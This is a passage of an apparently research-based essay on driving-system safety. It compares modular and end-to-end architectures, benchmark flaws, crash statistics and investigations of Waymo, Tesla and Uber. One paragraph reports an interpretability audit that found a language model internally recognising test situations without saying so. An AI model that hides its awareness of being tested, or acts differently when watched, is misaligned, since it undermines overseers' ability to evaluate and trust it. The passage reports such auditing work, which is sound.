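Some researchers now doubt that networks need to be untangled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons already have an understandable function. When he retrained an old image classifier with modern design improvements, he found that the share of easily interpreted neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. He estimates that about 90% of the neurons in a 32-billion-parameter language model have one main function. He calls all this a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,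 Part 2*, found that neurons in language models can be used to steer behaviour about as well as trained tools, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

If Cammarata is right that each neuron has one main function, people could study perception networks directly instead of through an approximate copy. Their explanations would be more accurate and compact proofs perhaps less wasteful, but a neuron with one main function can still fail to detect a pedestrian.

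Two leading teams no longer make complete explanations their main goal. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the Google DeepMind team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand fully how networks work. The team now favours research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer language models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading it. Another is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult.

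Translating a model's internal numbers into text has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe the numbers and a second to reconstruct them from the description. A description that allows a good reconstruction must contain a lot of information about the original numbers. Training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, but the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

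Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models, before its release. The descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented a situation as a test but its output didn't mention this, and the researchers supported these findings with independent methods. Lindsey writes that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In a car, the monitor is often the primary defence against a network's mistakes, so these tools could supplement but not replace a radar-based emergency brake.

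## Controlled comparisons of modular and end-to-end driving

Researchers could test whether a designed interface makes driving safer by building the same car with and without one and comparing how the two drive. Kapse (2026) notes a lack of comprehensive studies that do this in a narrative review, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*. Existing work does include a theoretical prediction, experiments that change one part of a system, and benchmarks that compare very different systems.

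### A prediction about data

In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argued that a driving system trained end to end can need exponentially more examples than one built from parts with a clear meaning. If a system is allowed to fail on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs but actually fails on 2*ε*, a tester needs 1/(2*ε*) inputs on average to find one failure, or 500 million when *ε* is 10⁻⁹. With far fewer inputs, the tester cannot distinguish this system from an adequate one. They expect training to need several orders of magnitude more examples than this testing does.

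Splitting the system helps if an accident requires several things to go wrong together. Suppose the car hits another vehicle only if its detector misses the vehicle (*z*₁) and the vehicle is in a dangerous position (*z*₂). Then

P(accident) = P(*z*₂) · P(*z*₁ | *z*₂)

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the detector misses dangerous vehicles no more often than others, because dangerous vehicles are close and therefore easier to detect, and unusual types are more likely to be at the side of the road. The risk is then at most the probability of a miss times the probability that a vehicle is in a dangerous position. If the detector misses one vehicle in 10,000, and one vehicle in 100 is in a dangerous position, the risk is at most one in a million, and a few hundred thousand examples are enough to estimate both probabilities. For *T* events, the bound is the product of their probabilities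 times *c*ᵀ, where *c* allows for some dependence. Three events with a probability of 10⁻⁶ each and *c* = 1.1 give a bound of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

The three-sensor vote in RSS relies on a similar assumption, which is just as hard to check here. It is plausible for cars in daylight but less so for pedestrians. Someone in dark clothes on an unlit road is in danger partly because she is hard to detect. If the detector misses people in danger 50 times as often as others, the true risk is 50 times the estimate.

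The bound for the whole car also includes the probability of an accident when every module works. The paper assumes that this probability is close to zero and gives a tyre explosion as an example. But this term would also cover an accident caused by a mattress on the road that no module was designed to detect, and bounding it by testing again takes on the order of 1/*ε* inputs. Testing any system as a whole requires that much data, whether it is modular or not, so the modular system's smaller data requirement comes from the paper's assumptions about how the parts fail.

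More recent theory suggests that the penalty for end-to-end training varies greatly. This theory covers models that reach an answer in *T* steps, such as language models that reason in words. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) cites a result that, for some tasks, a learner shown only final answers needs a number of examples proportional to *T*, which is much milder than exponential growth. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs the opposite case, in which the steps are hard to learn but the final answer requires no examples. A driving network might similarly learn to brake for every large object without learning to tell lorries from buses. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that no single measure of a task's complexity can identify all the tasks for which the number of examples needed grows more slowly than *T*.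 The size of the penalty in driving therefore has to be determined by experiment.

### Planners with and without perception tasks

In 2023, Hu and colleagues trained UniAD's planner once alone and once together with tracking, mapping and forecasting. They used nuScenes, which has 1,000 recorded scenes of about 20 seconds each. With the additional tasks, the share of planned paths that collided with recorded traffic fell from 0.77% to 0.43%, and the average distance from the human driver's path fell from 1.13 to 1.00 metres.

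A perception task can help in two ways, which Guan and colleagues call auxiliary supervision and auxiliary interfaces. Supervision improves the network's features during training, and developers can remove the task's output afterwards. An interface stays in the finished car, where engineers can use it for debugging and monitoring. Only an interface gives a monitor named quantities to check, so training on perception tasks can improve driving without making a safety proof easier.

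In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of supervision more directly. They trained the same network on real driving data, with and without additional simulated images. They used only perception labels from the simulator so that the network wouldn't copy the simulated driver's style. Adding the simulated data raised the score from 85.4 to 86.4 on NAVSIM v1, a benchmark of recorded drives, and from 28.3 to 31.4 on its harder successor. The gains are consistent but modest, and some may come from the extra images rather than their labels.

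Planners can also do well without such labels. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language-action model without boxes, maps, depth or occupancy. On nuScenes, which it had never trained on, its collision rate was 0.30%, compared with 0.31% for UniAD, and its average distance from the human path was 0.49 metres, compared with 1.03. But the two systems differ in almost every way, not only in the labels they use. CLEAR started from a pretrained vision-language model and trained on about 3.1 million simulated driving samples. Its training also included answering questions about images, which is another way to teach a network human concepts.

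### Why recorded drives can mislead

On some benchmarks of recorded drives, a network can score well without images. Nguyen and colleagues include a small network that receives only data about the car's own motion, and so would drive straight into a stationary obstacle. It scored 65.6 on NAVSIM v1, where human drivers scored 94.5. On a Waymo benchmark of rare situations it scored 7.31, against 7.51 for a network with cameras and 8.10 for human drivers.

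Scores on recordings can also disagree with closed-loop results because a system's errors don't affect later frames and other road users don't react to what it does. Guan and colleagues point out that scoring against a recording also means taking one person's choice as the right answer, even if overtaking a cyclist and waiting behind her would both have been safe.

Daniel Dauner and colleagues showed in 2023 that a planner can score well in closed loop but poorly for resemblance to human driving, or the reverse. They used nuPlan, a benchmark based on real traffic. Every planner received a map and a list of road users, so the test didn't involve perception. Their rule-based planner followed the lane centre, simulated 15 variations of speed and sideways position, and chose the best. It scored 92 to 93 out of 100 in closed loop, well ahead of the learned planners, but only 42 for resemblance.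 A learned planner that scored 86 for resemblance scored only 50 to 54 in closed loop.

Learned planners have since caught up. In 2025 Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained one entirely by having simulated cars drive among copies of themselves, without human examples. It set a record on nuPlan. The weakness of learned planners in 2023 therefore seems to have come from imitating recorded drives rather than from learning itself.

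### Closed-loop scores in 2026

Most closed-loop research on complete systems uses CARLA. Bench2Drive has 220 routes with an average length of 150 metres. According to *BLUE* (2026), they cover 44 kinds of scenario, 23 weather conditions and 12 towns. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of one to two kilometres. The success rate is the share of routes that a system finishes in time without a traffic violation. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. Hitting a pedestrian halves the score, so a system could hit one on every tenth route and still average 95 if it completed every route with no other violations.

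The first three rows below come from Shi and colleagues and the rest from Nguyen and colleagues. SimLingo is another vision-language-action model, and TFv6 combines perception tasks with driving. PDM-Lite is a set of hand-written rules that receives the true state from the simulator.

| System | Input | Bench2Drive score | Bench2Drive success | Longest6 v2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | six cameras | 45.8 | 16.4% | 4.6 |
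| SimLingo | front camera | 85.1 | 67.3% | 13.1 |
| CLEAR | front camera | 86.8 | 69.5% | 39.9 |
| TFv6 | cameras all round | 91.6 | 79.5% | 43 |
| TFv6, larger network | cameras, lidar, radar | 95.2 | 86.8% | 62 |
| PDM-Lite | true state | 97.0 | 92.3% | 73 |

Shi and colleagues call their results a new state of the art, but TFv6 had scored higher seven months earlier. Small differences in score mean little, because a single route on Bench2Drive changes the success rate by almost half a percentage point, and Nguyen and colleagues report 22 for SimLingo on Longest6 v2 instead of 13.1. The ranking also depends on the measure. *WZPlanner* (2026) reports tests on 76 work-zone scenarios, each run in clear daylight, foggy dusk and a storm at night. A planner with cameras and lidar had the highest driving score, while SimLingo had the highest success rate.

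The type of architecture predicts little about driving performance. UniAD and TFv6 both train on perception tasks, yet their scores are far apart. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports success rates on Bench2Drive from 39.6% to 57.7% for vision-language-action models, all lower than those of SimLingo and CLEAR.

Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. CLEAR learned first by imitation and then by trial and error in the simulator. During the second stage, Shi and colleagues froze the parts that process images and language and trained only a correction to the planned path and speed. Better use of the same perception raised the score on Longest6 v2 from 18.4 to 39.9 and the success rate from zero to 25%.

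Networks in CARLA usually learn to imitate a program that has access to the simulator's true state. That program may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry, who doesn't appear in the network's images. Nguyen and colleagues restricted the program to what the network's sensors could detect and made it more cautious at night and in heavy rain. The program drove as well as before, and a network trained on its driving scored 34.1 on Longest6 v2, up from 22.5 with the original program.

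Adding either lidar or radar to the smaller TFv6 also raised its score from 43 to 52, and adding both raised it to 54. But even with lidar and radar, TFv6 performed poorly in a town it had never trained on. On 20 routes there averaging 12 kilometres, it scored 4.0 on a scale adjusted for distance, compared with 14.7 after training in that town and 58.5 for PDM-Lite.

### When the benchmark does the steering

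Some published closed-loop scores are unreliable. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) found that Bench2Drive's standard controller often ignores a network's steering. The controller calculates one steering angle from the network's planned path and another from the next point on the prescribed route. It uses the second if it is smaller or if the car has strayed too far. In some scenarios, it used the second angle in more than half of all frames.

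Switching this off on a ten-route subset cut UniAD's score from 53.4 to 19.8 and its success rate from 30% to zero. VAD, a similar planner, stayed at about 52. A program that ignored all sensors, drove at 5 metres a second and steered towards the next route point scored 48.6. Ten routes are a small sample, but a blind program should not score close to two well-known planners.

They also found that the benchmark placed route points about ten times further ahead than the training data did. Correcting this raised UniAD's score to 26.1 and VAD's to 59.3. When they investigated UniAD's low score, they found that it perceived the scene and predicted traffic well, but that its planner made little use of this information. Accurate perception and prediction outputs are therefore no evidence that a jointly trained planner relies on them.

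Even a flawless result on Bench2Drive would provide little evidence, because its 220 routes total only 33 kilometres. If the routes were independent random samples of driving, 220 successes would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.4% of such routes end in failure. Researchers chose the scenarios for their difficulty, so the results apply to those scenarios and not to ordinary city driving.

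### Finding the part that failed

Benchmarks are better at revealing where a system fails. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, built 100 pairs of CARLA routes. Each pair has the same place and traffic, but one route contains something new, such as an animal instead of a pedestrian. Across seven learned systems, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% of its original value. The table shows three of them and a rule-based planner:

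| System | Input | Success, familiar | Success, changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | front camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | true objects | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | true state | 97.0% | 95.3% |

PlanT 2.0 is a learned planner that receives the true positions of objects, yet its performance fell more than that of TransFuser++, which has to perceive them. At one kind of roadworks, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell from 100 to zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign, because it had learned to go around cones. Perfect perception evidently doesn't prevent a learned planner from relying on shortcuts. The rule-based planner's result is less impressive than it looks, because the team had extended its rules to handle the new scenarios.

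TransFuser++, the predecessor of TFv6, outputs boxes around objects as well as a plan, so the researchers could often trace its mistakes:

- On a fully blocked road, it detected a vehicle in its way but planned to continue at full speed. A simple safe-distance rule applied to that box would have stopped the car.
- It drove into unfamiliar obstacles that were clearly visible in the lidar data but for which it produced no box. A modular car with the same detector would have passed this error on, because its planner would have received an empty road.
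- It reported cars parked at odd angles as if they were parked normally, but sometimes steered around them correctly anyway. Here the jointly trained planner absorbed the error, whereas a planner that relied on the box might have clipped a corner of the car.

The blocked road shows the drawback of letting the plan differ from the detected boxes. TransFuser++'s boxes are a by-product of training, and nothing forces the plan to match them. An error can also be harmless in both designs. HiP-AD, a camera-only system, was more likely to detect animals as pedestrians if they had visible, human-like legs, and it was then more likely to brake. A test of animal detection would count this as a failure, even though braking was correct.

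Every system failed when the researchers blocked the road with a large wall, usually printed with a photograph of a road. Combined scores fell from around 100 to zero. SimLingo followed the printed road and identified a vehicle in the picture. TransFuser++ failed to brake even though it had lidar, which measures the distance to a wall regardless of what is printed on it. A factory scanner with a fixed stopping zone would have triggered a stop, so a designed sensor is of limited use if a learned planner does not have to act on its readings.

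### Bad weather and failed cameras

Delcore's master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation* (2026), tested UniAD and another end-to-end planner, ST-P3, under 24 conditions that included bad weather, poor lighting, distorted images and sensor failures. When cameras crashed, UniAD detected nothing ("misses" in the RSS paper's terms), while ST-P3 reported objects that didn't exist ("ghosts"). A monitor that used UniAD's output would then classify the road as clear, so it would also need to check that the cameras were working.

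Both planners have named perception outputs, which Delcore used to predict in real time how much the risk had risen. The outputs of the earliest perception stages gave the best warnings. A predictor trained on severe conditions also worked in milder ones, but one trained on milder conditions failed badly in severe ones. A warning calibrated in light rain would therefore be unreliable in a storm.

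Bad weather and hidden objects can delay perception as well as cause errors, according to *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). A delay adds to the response time in the RSS formula, so the car needs a longer gap even if the detection is accurate.

Delcore's thesis did not include a modular system for comparison. Other work shows that errors in a separate detector don't always affect the car's braking. In 2023 Ningfei Wang and colleagues took published methods of hiding stop signs from detectors and tested them on complete driving systems in simulation. None of the methods made the car run the sign. When the team redesigned the attack to account for how the car approaches a sign, the car ran the sign much more often. Testing a detector alone can therefore overstate the danger of one attack and miss the danger of another.

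### Adding rules to a learned planner

Guan and colleagues conclude from their survey that most public papers on end-to-end driving offer empirical safety improvements rather than formal guarantees. Formal verification of these systems is much less developed than benchmarking. Guan and colleagues expect practical systems to need a monitor or fallback planner around the learned planner. They ask researchers to report how often this backup intervenes, since a system may otherwise score well on a benchmark even though its learned planner is poor.

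In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) added a separate component to the TransFuser++ network that checks its planned path against explicit rules about risk, lanes and right of way. If the path is too risky, a conventional planner takes over. In CARLA scenarios where other vehicles, including emergency vehicles, ran a red light, the combined system had 89% fewer collisions than the network alone.

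The network was the same in both cases, so the improvement is due to the added component. But that component also had better information. TransFuser++ supplied the objects' positions, while the simulator supplied their true speeds and lanes, the map, and which vehicles were emergency vehicles. On a real road, perception would have to provide all of this information, as it would for any monitor.

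## Driving records, crashes and recalls

Driving on public roads tests the sensors, software and vehicle together, and exposes them to hazards that researchers didn't think to put in a simulation. A company whose cars drive enough miles can measure how often they crash without understanding how their networks work. What that measurement proves depends on the number of miles and on whether the software and the roads stay the same.

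### What miles can prove

The 3/*n* rule for test stops also works for miles, provided that crashes happen independently. If a fleet drives 200 million miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is below 1.5 per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate for human drivers at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, so the fleet would need between 214 and 273 million miles without a death to show that it matches them. A single fatal crash raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7.

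In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock concluded that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would have kept the test fleets of the time busy for decades or centuries. More precise estimates require far more driving. Measuring a death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires observing about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, or driving 8 billion miles at 1.2 deaths per 100 million. Measuring it to within 5% takes 16 times as many miles.

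Fleets have grown since then. Waymo's robotaxis drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, driving 8 billion miles would still take 40 years. Crashes that injure someone are far more common than fatal ones, so a fleet can establish its injury rate much sooner.

All these figures assume that future driving resembles past driving. In a mailing-list discussion among engineers about the RAND estimate, Thomas (2016) added in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the estimate holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human driving used for comparison. A move to a new city can make that assumption false.

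A software update can also make a driving record less relevant to the current system. Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA, and was adding about two million a week. Weeks later, a new release introduced a fault that made cars drive past stopped school buses. That release was in wide use for about two months, or roughly 17 million miles. If no serious injuries had occurred in those miles, they would have shown a rate below 0.18 per million miles, only slightly under the human rate of 0.22 in the areas where Waymo operates. Earlier miles still deserve some weight because most of the software carries over from one release to the next, but how much is a matter of judgement.

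### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers. Its most detailed version covers 170.7 million miles up to December 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It uses the methods of a peer-reviewed 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues, which covered 56.7 million miles.

The crash counts come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA under its Standing General Order. The crash rates for human drivers come from police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes. It counts every crash in which one of its vehicles hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault, unless the vehicle was legally parked.

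Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but it would look twice as bad if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
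|---|---|---|---|---|
| any reported injury | 666 | 122 | 82% | 78–85% |
| airbag deployed in any vehicle | 278 | 48 | 83% | 77–87% |
| serious injury or death | 38 | 3 | 92% | 77–98% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals here are approximate and treat the human rate as exact, so they account for chance but not for bias in the comparison. Bias could reverse the result for injuries only if it made the human rate more than five times too high. Without any correction for unreported crashes, for example, the reduction would still be 73%. The result for serious injuries is less certain because it depends on three crashes.

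The choice of comparison drivers still has a large effect on the percentage. Human drivers have 7.47 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's San Francisco comparison and 1.98 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.77, a reduction of 90% against local drivers but only 61% against those in Phoenix. The type of crash matters too. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% rarer than expected, while those in which one vehicle ran into the back of another were only 44% rarer. (The second group includes crashes in which someone else ran into a Waymo.)

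The latest update, from September 2026, extends the record to 270 million miles and adds Atlanta. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death, but doesn't report deaths separately. Even if there had been no deaths, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, at the lower end of the human range.

One objection is that the comparison group includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims in which Waymo, over 25.3 million miles, had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. This only partly answers the objection, because the study doesn't separate sober drivers from drunk ones. The insurer Swiss Re also conducted the study with Waymo.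 Another limit, according to analysts quoted by Quartz (2026), is that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven vehicles, using reports from every company that files them. The comparison doesn't depend on mileage. If intersection crashes fall faster than crashes overall, their share of the total must shrink. The mix is consistent with Waymo's figures, but this method can't show whether crashes became rarer overall.

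Together, this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people on those streets than the average local driver would have. The evidence is weaker for freeways because the human rates exclude them. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

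### Tesla's record

Most of Tesla's data concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes while a driver watches and remains responsible. Tesla executives have said that a car using it is ten times safer than one driven by a person. In June 2026 two US senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, asked NHTSA to examine such claims. Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026) and drawing on a Reuters investigation, lists four problems:

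- Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with national data on crashes after which a vehicle was towed away, a broader group. If towing were twice as common as airbag deployment, a fleet of average safety would appear to crash half as often as others.
- The comparison group was the whole US fleet, which is much older than the average Tesla and lacks many modern safety features.
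- A crash counts against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact. NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over eight seconds before a crash to try to prevent it, Tesla's figures leave the crash out.
- Tesla collects the data over mobile networks, so a crash that destroys the car's transmitter may never appear.

All four would make FSD look safer than it is, but nobody outside Tesla can calculate by how much. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drive. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode as part of a defect investigation (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*).

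Tesla also redacts details of crashes from its public reports. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which a Tesla with driver assistance engaged was stationary in a live lane. The reasons are redacted. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three fatal crashes to the public count. Without mileage data, such counts can't show that FSD is dangerous either. Tesla accounts for most reports about driver-assistance systems, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this mainly to the size of Tesla's fleet.

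There is less data on Tesla's driverless taxis. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), an October file on a petition about speeding, estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles. It lists four incidents and no crashes, but gives no mileage from which to calculate a rate.

Waymo's record can't be fairly ranked against Tesla's, because the crash definitions and comparison groups differ and FSD drives on many kinds of road across the country. The larger obstacle is that a human driver supervises FSD and can correct its errors. Suppose a system fails to stop at one red light in 1,000, and its driver catches 99 of every 100 such errors. The car then runs one red light in 100,000. Without the driver it would run 100 times as many, but the supervised crash record would not show this.

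### The Uber crash

To explain why a particular crash happened, investigators need to know what the system detected and how it used that information, which crash rates don't show. The most detailed public account of this kind is of the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test vehicle killed a pedestrian.

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber's modified Volvo was approaching at about 44 mph (20 metres a second) with lidar, radar and cameras, all of which were working. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's logs:

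| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
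| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

The radar made the first detection, and the lidar made all the later ones. The software predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it had only the current position and could not tell that the object was moving across the road.

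At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, two positions a second apart would have been enough to show that she was approaching the car's lane. The lidar supplied those positions, but the software discarded her earlier ones each time it changed her label. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software used the goal attached to that label to predict that she would move along the left lane instead of across it. It gave objects in the class "other" no goal and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

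The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, that might not have been enough, because it also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only if it classified them as pedestrians continuously.

The car still had time to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 metres away. Braking at 7 m/s², the system's limit, would have taken about 29 metres from its speed at that point. The software did not place the woman in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when only about 22 metres remained.

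Uber had also designed the system to wait one second after detecting an emergency, to avoid braking hard on false alarms. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the wait, the car was designed to slow down only gradually. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Maximum permitted braking starting 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced this to about 17 mph if it had taken effect at once.

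Detection worked, but the system failed because its designers had given it a fixed list of classes and rules that tied an object's expected movement to its class. A person's position and speed don't depend on how the system classifies her. A safe-distance rule such as RSS would not have helped if its input had been the same stationary object in the next lane. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as allowed even when braking can't prevent a collision.

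The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she was distracted by her phone, rather than any of this. It also found that failings in Uber's management of safety contributed to the crash. Uber had relied on the operator as the main protection in emergencies, and the Volvo's own collision-avoidance system was switched off during automated driving.

### Waymo and school buses

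In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped but then drove on too early. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the way. By this account, the fault lay in prediction and the ranking of two rules, not in detection.

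Waymo's update stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting. It reached the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November 2025. According to the recall report, the rollout followed "successful validation", but the report doesn't describe the tests or their results.

The violations continued on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, also reports that five human drivers passed the bus.

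This was a different failure from the one in the recall. The update may have corrected the fault Waymo found, but the car could still break the same rule in another way. The preliminary account doesn't explain why the car needed to ask for confirmation. Its perception may have been uncertain about the signals, or a rule may have required confirmation regardless of what the car detected.

In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) lists 19 violations reported by schools in Austin and six from Atlanta, and includes Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citation since March.

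That reply is encouraging, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many stopped school buses the cars encountered. If the cars had been passing one stopped bus in 1,000, it would take about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Citations also depend on whether a camera or a police officer records the violation, and cars encounter fewer stopped school buses in the summer, when schools close.

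### Tesla in glare and at red lights

Perception is much more clearly at fault in NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021. It added software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, that software didn't detect the poor visibility, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's records show more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

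This software checks whether the vehicle is within its operational design domain, but it depends on the cameras whose failure it should detect, which is the weakness the National Academies described. A radar or fog sensor could provide a more independent check.

Tesla began work on an update in June 2024 and concluded that it might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA escalated the case in March 2026, it did not know which cars had the update. It also believed that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. The escalated investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

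In its July letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect an object, the greatest distance at which it can classify one, and the accuracy of its relative speed measurements, each in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. A braking calculation needs these quantities. A car travelling at 30 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 90 metres to stop, so if fog reduces detection to 60 metres, no planner can prevent the crash at that speed. NHTSA also asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

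The causes are harder to separate in the investigation of red-light and wrong-lane violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. EVMagz reported that the number of reports had risen to 80 by December 2025. Some drivers complained that the car's screen showed the wrong colour for a traffic light, which suggests a perception error. In other cases the car stopped at a red light and then drove into the intersection. It might have misread the light, responded to another lane's signal, or identified the right signal and planned badly.

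Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so the fault seemed to be repeatable there. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem at that intersection, but NHTSA's file doesn't describe what Tesla changed or how Tesla tested the change. A correction that works at one intersection would be weak evidence that the problem is solved at others, unless Tesla had found a cause that they share.

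### Finding the cause

Named intermediate outputs clearly helped in the Uber case. The logs contained a class and a predicted path for each moment, so investigators could match every reset of the tracking history to a change of label, and engineers knew which rule to change. A network that mapped pixels directly to steering would have left only a video and the steering commands. Engineers could have probed the network for a representation of the pedestrian, but the results would have been uncertain.

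The evidence from Waymo is more mixed. The company could describe its fault in terms of prediction and priority, which suggests that its engineers could inspect those steps. But the engineers could also have found the faulty release by running the old and new software on the same recordings and comparing the results. That method works for any architecture, although it shows when a fault appeared rather than how the fault works.

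A display or log of named outputs can also mislead if the planner makes little use of those outputs, as UniAD's planner did in simulation. Even if a Tesla's screen showed the right colour, that wouldn't prove the car had used it in planning.

Outsiders often can't examine these questions because the records are secret or redacted. Tesla may know exactly why its cars stopped in live lanes, but the public can't learn it from a redacted report. If its logs are secret, a modular system is no easier for the public to diagnose than an end-to-end one.

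These cases also don't show which architecture is safer. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar, follow detailed maps and have no driver, while Teslas with FSD rely on cameras, drive almost anywhere and have a driver. Any of these differences could affect the crash rate more than having a designed interface does. Investigations are also a biased sample, because they start from failures that someone noticed and reported and leave out crashes that a good interface prevented. To isolate the effect of architecture, a company would have to run both designs with the same sensors, in the same cars and on the same streets. If one design had the human rate of 3.9 injury crashes per million miles and the other's rate were 20% lower, each would need to drive about 90 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. If the first design had Waymo's rate of 0.71 instead, each would need about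 500 million miles.

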